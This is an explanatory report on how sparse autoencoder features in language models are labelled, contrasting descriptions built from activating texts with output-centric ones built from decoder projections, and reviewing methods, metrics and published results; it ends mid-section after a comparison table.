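# Output-centric descriptions of sparse autoencoder features

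## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how it gets a label

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that splits a language model's internal activity into many separate components, called features. Each feature is active on some pieces of text and inactive on nearly all others. One may respond to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another to errors in computer code. Training doesn't label the features, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one stands for. Because a single autoencoder can have millions of features, researchers usually have a second language model write a short, plain-language description of each one.

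Most of these descriptions are input-centric, meaning that the second model writes them from texts that activate the feature. An output-centric description is based on the tokens or text that the feature makes more or less likely. The difference matters most to people who want to use a feature to change what a model writes, since the texts that activate it are only indirect evidence of how it will affect the output.

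Researchers turned to features because neurons, the units built into the network, proved hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover the directions that represent the individual concepts.

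### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, it is a list of 512 numbers. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, later layers can still use what earlier layers contributed.

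After the last layer, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. This step is the final normalisation. It then multiplies the vector by the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The product is one score per token, the logit, and a last formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

$$\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\text{final}}), \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

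Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising just one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against each other token by about 2.7.

A change to the residual stream halfway through the model can affect the logits directly, through the unembedding, or indirectly, by altering what later layers compute. Only the direct effect is easy to calculate from the model's weights.

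### Two equations and two vectors

An autoencoder attaches to one place in the model, often the residual stream after a chosen layer. Call the vector at that place $h$. The autoencoder encodes $h$ as a much longer list of numbers, $z$, and then decodes that list into an approximation of $h$. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which presents a recent method for describing features, writes the two steps as

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

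The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what training adjusts. The function $f$ leaves most entries of $z$ at zero. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. With ReLU, the same equations for a single feature $i$ are

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Every feature has two vectors, an encoder direction $e_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$. The feature activates when the dot product of $h$ and $e_i$, which measures how far $h$ points along $e_i$, exceeds a threshold. It then adds $d_i$, scaled by its activation $z_i$, to the reconstruction. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat the pair as the feature. In their terms, the encoder reads from the residual stream and the decoder writes into it, and either may be interpretable when the other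 is not.

Saying that a feature "writes" to the residual stream is shorthand, because researchers fit the autoencoder after the language model has finished training, and the model runs without it. When a feature is active, the residual stream already contains a part close to $z_i d_i$, and that part affects what the rest of the model computes.

The equations don't require $e_i$ and $d_i$ to be equal. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, made them equal, so that each feature had a single vector. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the one that defines it. Sharing the weights also halved the memory needed for them and removed any doubt about which vector to interpret. Bricken and colleagues kept two separate sets of weights, so what a feature detects can differ from what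 it contributes.

Training pulls the autoencoder towards two goals, an accurate reconstruction and few active features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, minimised the average of

$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activation, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The second term includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by pairing tiny activations with very long decoder vectors. The three autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so the features left up to 35% unexplained.

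Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed at zero throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, about 2% of the features in the smallest autoencoder were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Some of them might activate on a different or larger sample. A dead feature still has an encoder direction and a decoder direction.

The training objective also has no term for the language model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a feature's effects on the output can then serve as an independent check on whether the feature is real. But it also means that nothing in the procedure guarantees that a feature will have an effect on the output that anyone could describe.

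### How a feature gets its label

The standard labelling procedure began with neurons. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. Later that year Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues carried the idea over to autoencoder features. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, call it MaxAct, short for maximum activating examples. It has four steps:

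1. Run the language model over a large collection of texts and store the feature's activation on every token.
2. Rank the texts by how strongly they activate the feature and keep the top few. Many versions add some examples with weaker activations.
3. Put these examples into a prompt, together with the activations, and have an explainer model write a short description of what they share.
4. Test the description by checking whether a language model can use it to predict the feature's activations on other text.

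According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024) in *Automated Interpretability*, the explainer originally received the 20 texts with the strongest activations out of 50,000. Bills and colleagues then tested the description by simulation scoring. They gave it to another model, the simulator, which predicted an activation for each token of a passage. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

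Scores varied widely among the first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoders. The description "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than no description at all. Descriptions of neurons also scored poorly. In its summary of the GPT-2 work, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring 0.8 or more, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting.

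The choice of test passages affects the score. A unit that rarely activates is inactive on most random text, so Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mixture of random passages and top examples. This mixture mainly tests whether a description separates strong activations from zero. A neuron can look coherent in its strongest examples but not in its weaker ones, so Bricken and colleagues made the test harder by drawing half of their passages from across the whole range of activation. For each feature, Anthropic's Claude made 540 predictions, on 60 passages of nine tokens each. Features scored much higher than neurons, and a human rater who did not know which were which also rated features higher.

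The research group EleutherAI points out that simulation scoring favours broad descriptions. If a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word stop" still scores well because it covers every activating case, even though it also covers many cases where the feature doesn't activate. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, add that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the description.

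More importantly for output-centric work, every step of MaxAct concerns when the feature is active. Bills and colleagues also tried ablation scoring, a test that takes more compute. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model ran and measured how much the model's predictions changed, so simulation errors count more when they affect those predictions more. But the simulator still predicts only activations, so a correct description of the neuron's effect on the output doesn't improve the score unless it also helps predict when the neuron fires.

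Most people meet these labels in public collections. The largest is Neuronpedia, an open-source website with more than 50 million searchable features and other vectors from dozens of models. Its page for a feature typically shows the label beside the top activating texts, the share of tokens that activate the feature, and the output tokens it most favours. On one such page, the label "phrases that convey detailed descriptions and analyses" matches the favoured tokens, which include "description", "analysis" and "account". Another widely used set comes from the research organisation Transluce, which released descriptions of every neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The team trained a smaller explainer model to write these descriptions, which cover neurons rather than autoencoder features.

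Neuronpedia's older labels follow the method of Bills and colleagues, which gives the explainer only activating texts. A newer method, described in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* update, also gives it the feature's top output tokens and the tokens that come right after its strongest activations. The older method had labelled one feature as a mix of locations, political words and code. The feature's top output tokens were all cities, so the newer method labelled it "cities". For another feature, the token after each peak was always "8", so the explainer labelled the feature "say 8", even though its top output tokens were unrelated to that number. A label in a public collection may therefore be based on activating texts alone or on several kinds of evidence, depending on the method.

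### Steering and ablation

Recording activations leaves the model undisturbed. To find out what a feature changes, researchers intervene on it while the model runs. Steering raises the feature's activation or fixes it at a value that the text would not have produced. If the present activation is $z_i$ and the experimenter wants $c$, the residual stream becomes

$$h' = h + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

Holding the feature at a set value $c$ in this way is called clamping. Templeton and colleagues clamped their Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded activation, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Other experimenters add to the feature's existing activation. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) add a multiple of the autoencoder's strongest activation on the prompt. They also replace $h$ with the decoder's full output, so the next layer receives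 the reconstruction error as well as the intended change.

Ablation removes the feature's contribution:

$$h' = h - z_i\,d_i$$

Ablation is clamping with $c = 0$. Researchers compare the logits before and after ablation. Ablation and steering both move the residual stream along the decoder direction, and the encoder direction matters only through $z_i$. Ablation has no effect on tokens where the feature is already zero, so it needs text that activates the feature. Steering works on any text, even for a dead feature, but it can push the model into states that never arise in ordinary use.

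### What turns a feature on, and what it changes

A description can therefore cover what turns the feature on, what the feature changes once it is on, or both. Cunningham and colleagues studied one feature that activates only on apostrophes. Ablating it lowered the logit of "s" more than that of any other token. "Apostrophes" fairly describes what turns this feature on, and "predicts an s" describes its effect.

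The text that activates a feature often gives a good hint of the feature's effect on the model's output. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that activated on many kinds of programming error, and noted that this alone did not show what effect it had. When they clamped it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. Bricken and colleagues tested many features by giving Claude descriptions written from activating text and having it judge which tokens each feature would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Their model had only one layer, so its features acted on the logits almost directly, whereas a deeper model can have many layers between a feature and the output.

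OpenAI conceded in 2023 that its neuron descriptions left out downstream effects. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the activating texts would look the same in both cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is hard to identify from either its activating texts or its effect on the model's output alone. It activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

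## What activating inputs reveal and what they miss

Activating texts only partly explain the "trade war" feature, but for many purposes they are enough. Someone who wants to use a feature as a detector, for example to flag every conversation that touches on legal terms, needs to know which texts activate it and can ignore its effect on the model's output.

### The case for activating inputs

Activation records show directly which inputs a feature responds to. Researchers collect them by running the model on human-written text, without intervening on the model. One run over the corpus yields the activations of every feature in the autoencoder, and most of the remaining cost comes from the explainer model. In 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for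 earlier methods. The labels were similar to those written by humans.

The basic procedure can also be improved, for example by writing several candidate labels and keeping the one that best predicts the activations, as Transluce did for its neuron descriptions. To test how much this helps, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write five sentences that should activate a neuron according to its label and five that should not. A label passed if the first group activated the neuron more on average. Labels from a single attempt passed for 85.6% of neurons, and Transluce's selected labels passed for 89.8%.

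*SAGE* (2025) uses a language model agent to explain a feature over many rounds instead of in a single attempt. The agent proposes several explanations, tests them on the feature and revises them. It can keep more than one explanation if the feature responds to unrelated patterns.

The choice of test sentences also matters. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Testing it on "the bus will stop here" would show that the label "the word stop" is too broad, while testing it on a random sentence about gardening would not. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for these close negatives, which resemble the activating sentences but should not activate the feature. They also split each explanation into components and refine it through a branching search. Both changes improved the explanations, and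 the harder negatives exposed biases in existing methods.

### Wrong labels

Such refinements are needed because many published labels are wrong about the input. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia. One label described a feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label produced no activation. The feature actually responded to code in the Dart programming language. Another label was "third-person singular verbs", for a feature that responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The second mistake is understandable because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so every activating example fits the label, and only a counterexample would rule it out.

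Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, separate several ways in which a label can fit badly. Their clarity score tests whether a language model can use the label to write texts that activate the feature. They compare each of these texts with texts drawn at random from a corpus and compute

$$G = |2P - 1|$$

where $P$ is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the feature more strongly. A score of 0 means that the label is no better than a coin toss. Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural texts, after a model has sorted them by whether they express the labelled concept. Purity falls when unrelated texts also activate the feature strongly.

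One feature responds to the idiom of having something "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Texts about belts mostly failed to activate it, so clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity were still high, because the natural texts that activated the feature did contain the word "belt". A label can therefore fit the top examples and still be useless for predicting which new texts will activate the feature.

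In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues measured how common such errors were in GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons. They sampled 300 of the 1,700 neurons that, by their count, had simulation scores of at least 0.8, so these labels were among the best available. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put them into sentences, and the team checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the label.

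The neurons activated on 64% of the cases their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the cases that activated the neurons. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

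How could these labels have scored above 0.8? Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation score came from ten passages, five with top activations and five drawn at random. If a share $q$ of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one random passage does is

$$1-(1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

With $q$ at one in a thousand, that is half a percent. The label would nearly always get a perfect score even though half of what it covers is wrong. Across the 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, although the sample was limited to scores above 0.8, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

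Some labels are too vague to be clearly right or wrong. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether the label "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both.

These figures are for neurons, which often respond to a mixture of things, and for an early version of the labelling method. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from EleutherAI, found autoencoder features much more interpretable than neurons, so 0.56 probably understates how well current labels fit them. Still, Puri and colleagues found a cluster of autoencoder features whose labels were close to the right concept but not specific enough to produce strong activations. Average clarity was 0.57 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features and 0.46 for one with about 65,000. They suspect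 that larger autoencoders split concepts more finely, making the exact concept harder for an explainer to put into words.

### Labels that change with the dataset

A label can also be accurate for one collection of texts and wrong for another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) lists the ten sentences from each of four datasets that most activated a given neuron in BERT, a 2018 Google language model. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and their dates, and its top sentences from novels described people taking objects out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

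Two annotators looked at each list without knowing whether it held top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 lists of neurons' top sentences, but in only 4 of 29 lists of random sentences. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the exercise with random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, and both annotators found patterns in 27 of 33 lists. Coherent top sentences were therefore no evidence that the model used that direction for anything.

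Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's internal space, so the sentences furthest along any direction differ from one dataset to the next. Nearby sentences in that space tend to be alike, so the top ten for a direction usually have something in common. And annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. The illusion was only partial, since the frequency of some common words rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased in all four datasets. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

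Autoencoder features should be less prone to this. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so it always has ten top sentences, whereas a sparse feature is zero on nearly all text, so its activating examples stand out. A mixed corpus also helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of neurons that predict a particular next token, drew its examples from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and found that each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. But it also notes that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. MaxAct still ranks only the texts in the corpus, so a feature that none of them activates looks dead.

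*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with partly random ones, in which either the decoder directions are fixed random vectors or the activation patterns are random. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. Training still adjusts the rest of each partly random autoencoder, so its features are not as arbitrary as Bolukbasi and colleagues' random directions. Even so, a good score on activating text is weak evidence that training has found a unit the model uses.

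### Why a correct label can miss the effect

Better examples and harder counterexamples can fix a label that is wrong about the input, but even a fully accurate input label describes only when the activation $z_i$ is above zero. That depends on the encoder direction $e_i$, not on the decoder direction $d_i$. If someone replaced $d_i$ with another vector and changed nothing else, every activation in the corpus would stay the same, and so would the examples MaxAct uses to label the feature. Steering the feature, however, would push the model in a different direction. The feature's effect depends on $d_i$ and on what later layers do with it, and activation records contain neither. This is why Liu and Deng call activation-based interpretation "correlational rather than mechanistic".

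The "trade war" feature is an example. A label such as "competition in business and finance" could score well on every activation test, yet anyone who amplified the feature to get business writing would get text about war. The label correctly describes the inputs that activate the feature, but it omits "war", the word the feature makes more likely.

One objection is that nobody can swap decoder directions freely, because training chooses them to fit the activations. If the activations are held fixed and the sparsity penalty is ignored, the decoder direction that minimises the reconstruction error is

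$$d_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i\,r_i]}{\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]}, \qquad r_i = h - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{j \neq i} z_j d_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the part of the residual stream that the other features leave unexplained, and $d_i$ is a weighted average of it over the places where feature $i$ is active. So the decoder direction depends on the activating texts. In the autoencoders that Liu and Deng examined for Google's Gemma 2 models, encoder and decoder directions were also closely aligned. This helps explain why activating texts often give a good hint of the feature's effect.

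The objection is partly right, but a feature's activating inputs can differ from the outputs it promotes even when its encoder and decoder directions are identical. Cunningham and colleagues used a single vector for both directions, and their apostrophe feature still activated on one token and promoted another. The language model's later layers and unembedding turn that vector into a change in the logits, and an activation record doesn't show how.

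Puri and colleagues' results suggest that better input-centric labelling does little to fill the gap. Besides the three activation scores, they measure faithfulness, which tests whether changing the feature makes the labelled concept appear in the output. They set the feature to several different strengths, let the model continue random texts, and have another model judge what share $R_k$ of the continuations express the concept at each strength $k$. With $R_0$ as the share when the feature is at zero,

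$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(\max_k R_k - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

A score of 1 means that at some strength every continuation expressed the concept. They tried several changes to the MaxAct procedure on 1,000 features from one layer of Gemma 2:

| MaxAct procedure | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sample answers in the prompt | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
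| 20 sample answers in the prompt | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 5 activating texts | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 50 activating texts | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as explainer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o as explainer | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.17 |

Each change improved all three activation scores but barely affected faithfulness. Only a very weak explainer, with 1 billion parameters, did much worse on faithfulness, at 0.10. In a separate comparison, labels written from the unembedding, without any activating texts, had the lowest clarity of the methods (0.38) but the highest faithfulness, 0.29 against 0.21 for MaxAct. That gap calls for some caution because MaxAct's faithfulness was about 0.17 in the paper's other comparisons, so the measure varies by a few hundredths. The measure also misses features that suppress a concept. Some features may have little effect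 on the output, in which case no label could score well.

Huang and colleagues tested causal role in another way, by moving activations from one prompt to another. In their example, a model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron labelled "years" represents the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The actual tasks included converting units, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. Because single neurons have little influence, they swapped the activations of groups of neurons, choosing those that GPT-4 had most confidently labelled with the relevant concept. For comparison, they also swapped random groups and groups whose activations closely tracked the concept in the test prompts.

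On most tasks, groups chosen by label did about as well as random groups. Groups labelled for numbers did better than random ones but far worse than groups chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

This result shows that GPT-4's labels failed, although it is sometimes taken as evidence against input-centric description in general. The labels were often wrong about activation too, so the test can't separate wrong labels from incomplete ones. The groups that worked best were themselves chosen from activations, so careful activation data can point to the parts of a model that matter. The test's result for single neurons also doesn't carry over directly to autoencoder features. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing one neuron altered the model's behaviour, whereas clamping one autoencoder feature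 made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The distinction behind the test still applies to features, because a feature's activations may track a concept without the model using that feature to produce the behaviour in question.

### Features with no describable effect

Some features may have no effect on the output to describe. If a feature reliably activates on legal terms and amplifying it changes nothing, the label "legal terms" is as complete as it can be. Such a feature is hard to distinguish from one whose effect is real but difficult to express in tokens.

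Liu and Deng identify features of this harder kind in attention, the mechanism by which one token position draws information from earlier ones. A feature can change which earlier positions a position draws from, or how strongly later positions draw on it, without making any recognisable word more likely. They picked out likely examples from the weights, removed each one while the model ran, and compared the result with removing a similar feature that had no such role. In the typical pair, removing the flagged feature changed the relevant attention at least nine times as much. A list of output tokens for such a feature might look like noise, even though the feature has a definite role.

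Features that seem to represent reasoning can both be mislabelled and have a weak effect. Researchers usually find them by comparing activations on worked reasoning with activations on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested such features by inserting particular tokens into text and by having a language model construct counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that autoencoders can favour simple cues that merely occur alongside reasoning. In a small steering study, changing the features made very little difference to benchmark results. Relabelling them as "words common in worked solutions" might make the description of the input more accurate, but there would still be almost no effect on those benchmarks to report.

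Such features can still score high on activating text. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the EleutherAI study of millions of features found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and an intervention-based score.

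## Reading a feature's output tokens from the weights

An activation record leaves out the decoder direction, but nobody has to run the language model to find it. Each decoder direction is one column of the autoencoder's matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the unembedding converts it into a list of tokens. VocabProj, short for vocabulary projection, builds a label from that list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues carry it out in four steps:

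1. Take the feature's decoder direction $d_i$.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to it.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Give the 50 highest-scoring and the 50 lowest-scoring tokens to an explainer model and ask for a one-sentence description.

The first three steps amount to

$$w_i = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(d_i)$$

A token's score is positive if the feature directly raises its logit and negative if the feature lowers it. The explainer, GPT-4o mini, receives the tokens with a warning that some may be noise, such as stray symbols or programming jargon. It also receives instructions to look for a specific theme and avoid broad answers.

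The prompt doesn't separate the top tokens from the bottom ones, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not distinguish the concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses. A feature labeled "war and conflict" could therefore make words about war either more or less likely, so it is worth checking the token scores before using the label for steering.

VocabProj takes little computation because it needs no corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated that, for all the feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2 2B, MaxAct needs about $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations, even with a modest sample of 25,000 short texts. VocabProj needs $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, about 140 times fewer. This reduction applies only to gathering the evidence, since both methods still need an explainer model to write every label.

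### A small example

Suppose that the residual stream has three dimensions and the vocabulary has four tokens. The model uses the same four vectors to embed tokens and to score them, and there is no normalisation. One feature has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the encoder direction (1, −0.5, 0). Taking the dot product of each direction with each token's vector gives

| Token | Token's vector | Decoder score | Encoder score |
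|---|---|---|---|
| war | (1, 1, 0) | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| market | (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| bird | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| peace | (−1, −1, 0) | −1.4 | −0.5 |

For "war", the decoder score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. VocabProj would list "war" at the top and "peace" at the bottom. The encoder scores put "market" first, so "market" activates this feature most strongly, while the feature promotes "war".

The activation $z_i$ scales the feature's effect on each token's logit without changing the order of those effects. At an activation of 2, the feature adds 2.8 to the logit of "war" and 1.2 to the logit of "market". The difference of 1.6 multiplies the odds of "war" against "market" by $e^{1.6}$, or about 5.

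The two directions in this example are further apart than usual, with a cosine similarity of about 0.18. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the autoencoders for Gemma-2 9B, Liu and Deng measured an average similarity of about 0.8 between a feature's encoder and decoder directions, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The average was much lower for Llama-3.1 8B, so contrasts like the one between "market" and "war" may be more common there.

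VocabProj normalises one decoder direction by itself, whereas the model normalises the whole residual stream, which contains many features at once. Dividing a vector by its own size scales every token's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. But the final normalisation also multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, which can reorder the tokens.

Liu and Deng checked how much normalising single features affected their attention scores, which they also calculate from decoder directions. Across layers, the average rank correlation between normalised and unnormalised scores was between 0.88 and 0.99. This suggests that normalising has little effect on how features rank by attention score, but they did not run the same check on token rankings or compare their scores with those obtained under the normalisation that the model applies to real text.

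### The logit lens and its descendants

VocabProj grew out of the logit lens, a 2020 technique for inspecting a model's predictions before its final layer. The logit lens takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding, skipping the remaining layers. In GPT-2, the result may be nonsense in the earliest layers. In later layers it becomes a plausible guess at the kind of word that comes next, and then it approaches the model's actual prediction.

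*U-Space* (2026) explains that the logit lens implicitly treats the remaining layers as if they pass the vector on unchanged. This is a reasonable approximation in many models because each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves most of it in place. But a model could rotate the stream at every layer and make exactly the same predictions as one that doesn't, and the lens would then produce nothing readable until the end.

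In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) applied the unembedding to single weight vectors. A feed-forward layer is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately. Each of its neurons has a "key", which determines how strongly the neuron activates, and a "value", which the neuron adds to the residual stream. Keys and values have similar roles to the encoder and decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder.

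They studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they found the passage that activated it most strongly and checked whether the token that came next was also the top-scoring token of the neuron's value vector. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never agreed. From layer 11 the agreement rose, reaching 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. One value vector in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 passages that most activated its neuron, as in "owing in large part".

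An agreement rate of 3.5% is far above chance but low in absolute terms. An exact match on the top token is a strict test, because a vector that promotes a whole family of words can easily have a top token other than the word that came next.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, therefore looked at longer lists. They also set out why the ranking is meaningful. In this report's notation, with $u_t$ for token $t$'s vector in the unembedding and normalisation left out, adding $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream gives

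$$p(t \mid h + z_i d_i) \;\propto\; e^{u_t \cdot h}\; e^{z_i\,(u_t \cdot d_i)}$$

Feature $i$'s direct effect on token $t$'s logit is the product of its activation $z_i$ and the score $u_t \cdot d_i$. The score comes from the weights and is the same for every text. The text changes only $z_i$, which scales every token's score by the same factor. The model's input therefore sets the strength of the direct effect but not its ranking of tokens.

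Graduate students examined the 30 top tokens for value vectors from every layer of the Wikipedia model and of GPT-2, looking for patterns shared by at least four tokens. One GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". The students also examined random vectors with similar statistics:

| Share of top tokens that fit a pattern | Value vectors | Random vectors |
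|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia model | 55.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-2 | 37% | 16% |

People can evidently find patterns in meaningless lists of tokens, just as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did with sentences, so the value vectors' results need to be compared with those of the random vectors. In GPT-2, the share of tokens that fit a pattern of any kind was a little over twice as high for value vectors as for random ones. For semantic patterns alone, it was about six times as high (24.9% against 4%).

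The full output of a feed-forward layer was harder to read. Apart from common function words and punctuation, only 11.8% of its top tokens in GPT-2 fitted a pattern. Splitting the output into separate vectors made it more readable, which is also the reason for trying the method on autoencoder features. The readings also had a practical use, because increasing the weight of ten value vectors cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

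### What the top of the list can hide

By 2024, researchers were applying the same calculation to autoencoder features. For a typical feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the scores of all 50,000 or so tokens form a bell curve with a few outliers at the high end. The outliers are often related words. For example, one feature promotes statistical terms. The lowest-scoring tokens are usually unrelated to each other, so the bottom 50 tokens in a VocabProj prompt may often be noise, although some features suppress a recognisable set of words.

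Some other features have distributions with two humps, each containing about half the vocabulary, depending on whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter. Such a feature slightly affects tens of thousands of tokens, so its top 50 could be an arbitrary sample of them. An explainer looking for a theme in those 50 tokens might find one that has little to do with the feature.

A list of top tokens can also make a feature look too narrow. The full distribution of one GPT-2 feature shows that it promotes tokens in capitals of any length, but its top tokens are all pairs of capital letters after a space, which suggests a feature for two-letter abbreviations. Researchers can test for a broader pattern by choosing a set of tokens in advance, such as all tokens in capitals or all past-tense verbs, and checking whether the set as a whole scores higher than the rest of the vocabulary. This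 requires someone to think of the right set first.

### Choosing which matrices to multiply

A feature has two directions, and a model has both an embedding and an unembedding, so there are four possible projections. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried all four before settling on the decoder direction and the unembedding. Their first test was small, with 64 Llama-3.1 8B features, 52 Gemma-2 2B features and only 24 for GPT-2 small. They wrote labels from each token list and scored them with their input-based test, which checks whether sentences written to fit a label activate the feature. The pass rates for Llama and GPT-2, with 95% confidence intervals, were

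| Projection | Llama-3.1 8B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder and unembedding | 0.27 (0.17–0.39) | 0.29 (0.12–0.50) |
| Encoder and unembedding | 0.14 (0.06–0.25) | 0.25 (0.12–0.46) |
| Decoder and embedding | 0.20 (0.11–0.31) | 0.25 (0.08–0.46) |
| Encoder and embedding | 0.16 (0.08–0.27) | 0.21 (0.08–0.42) |

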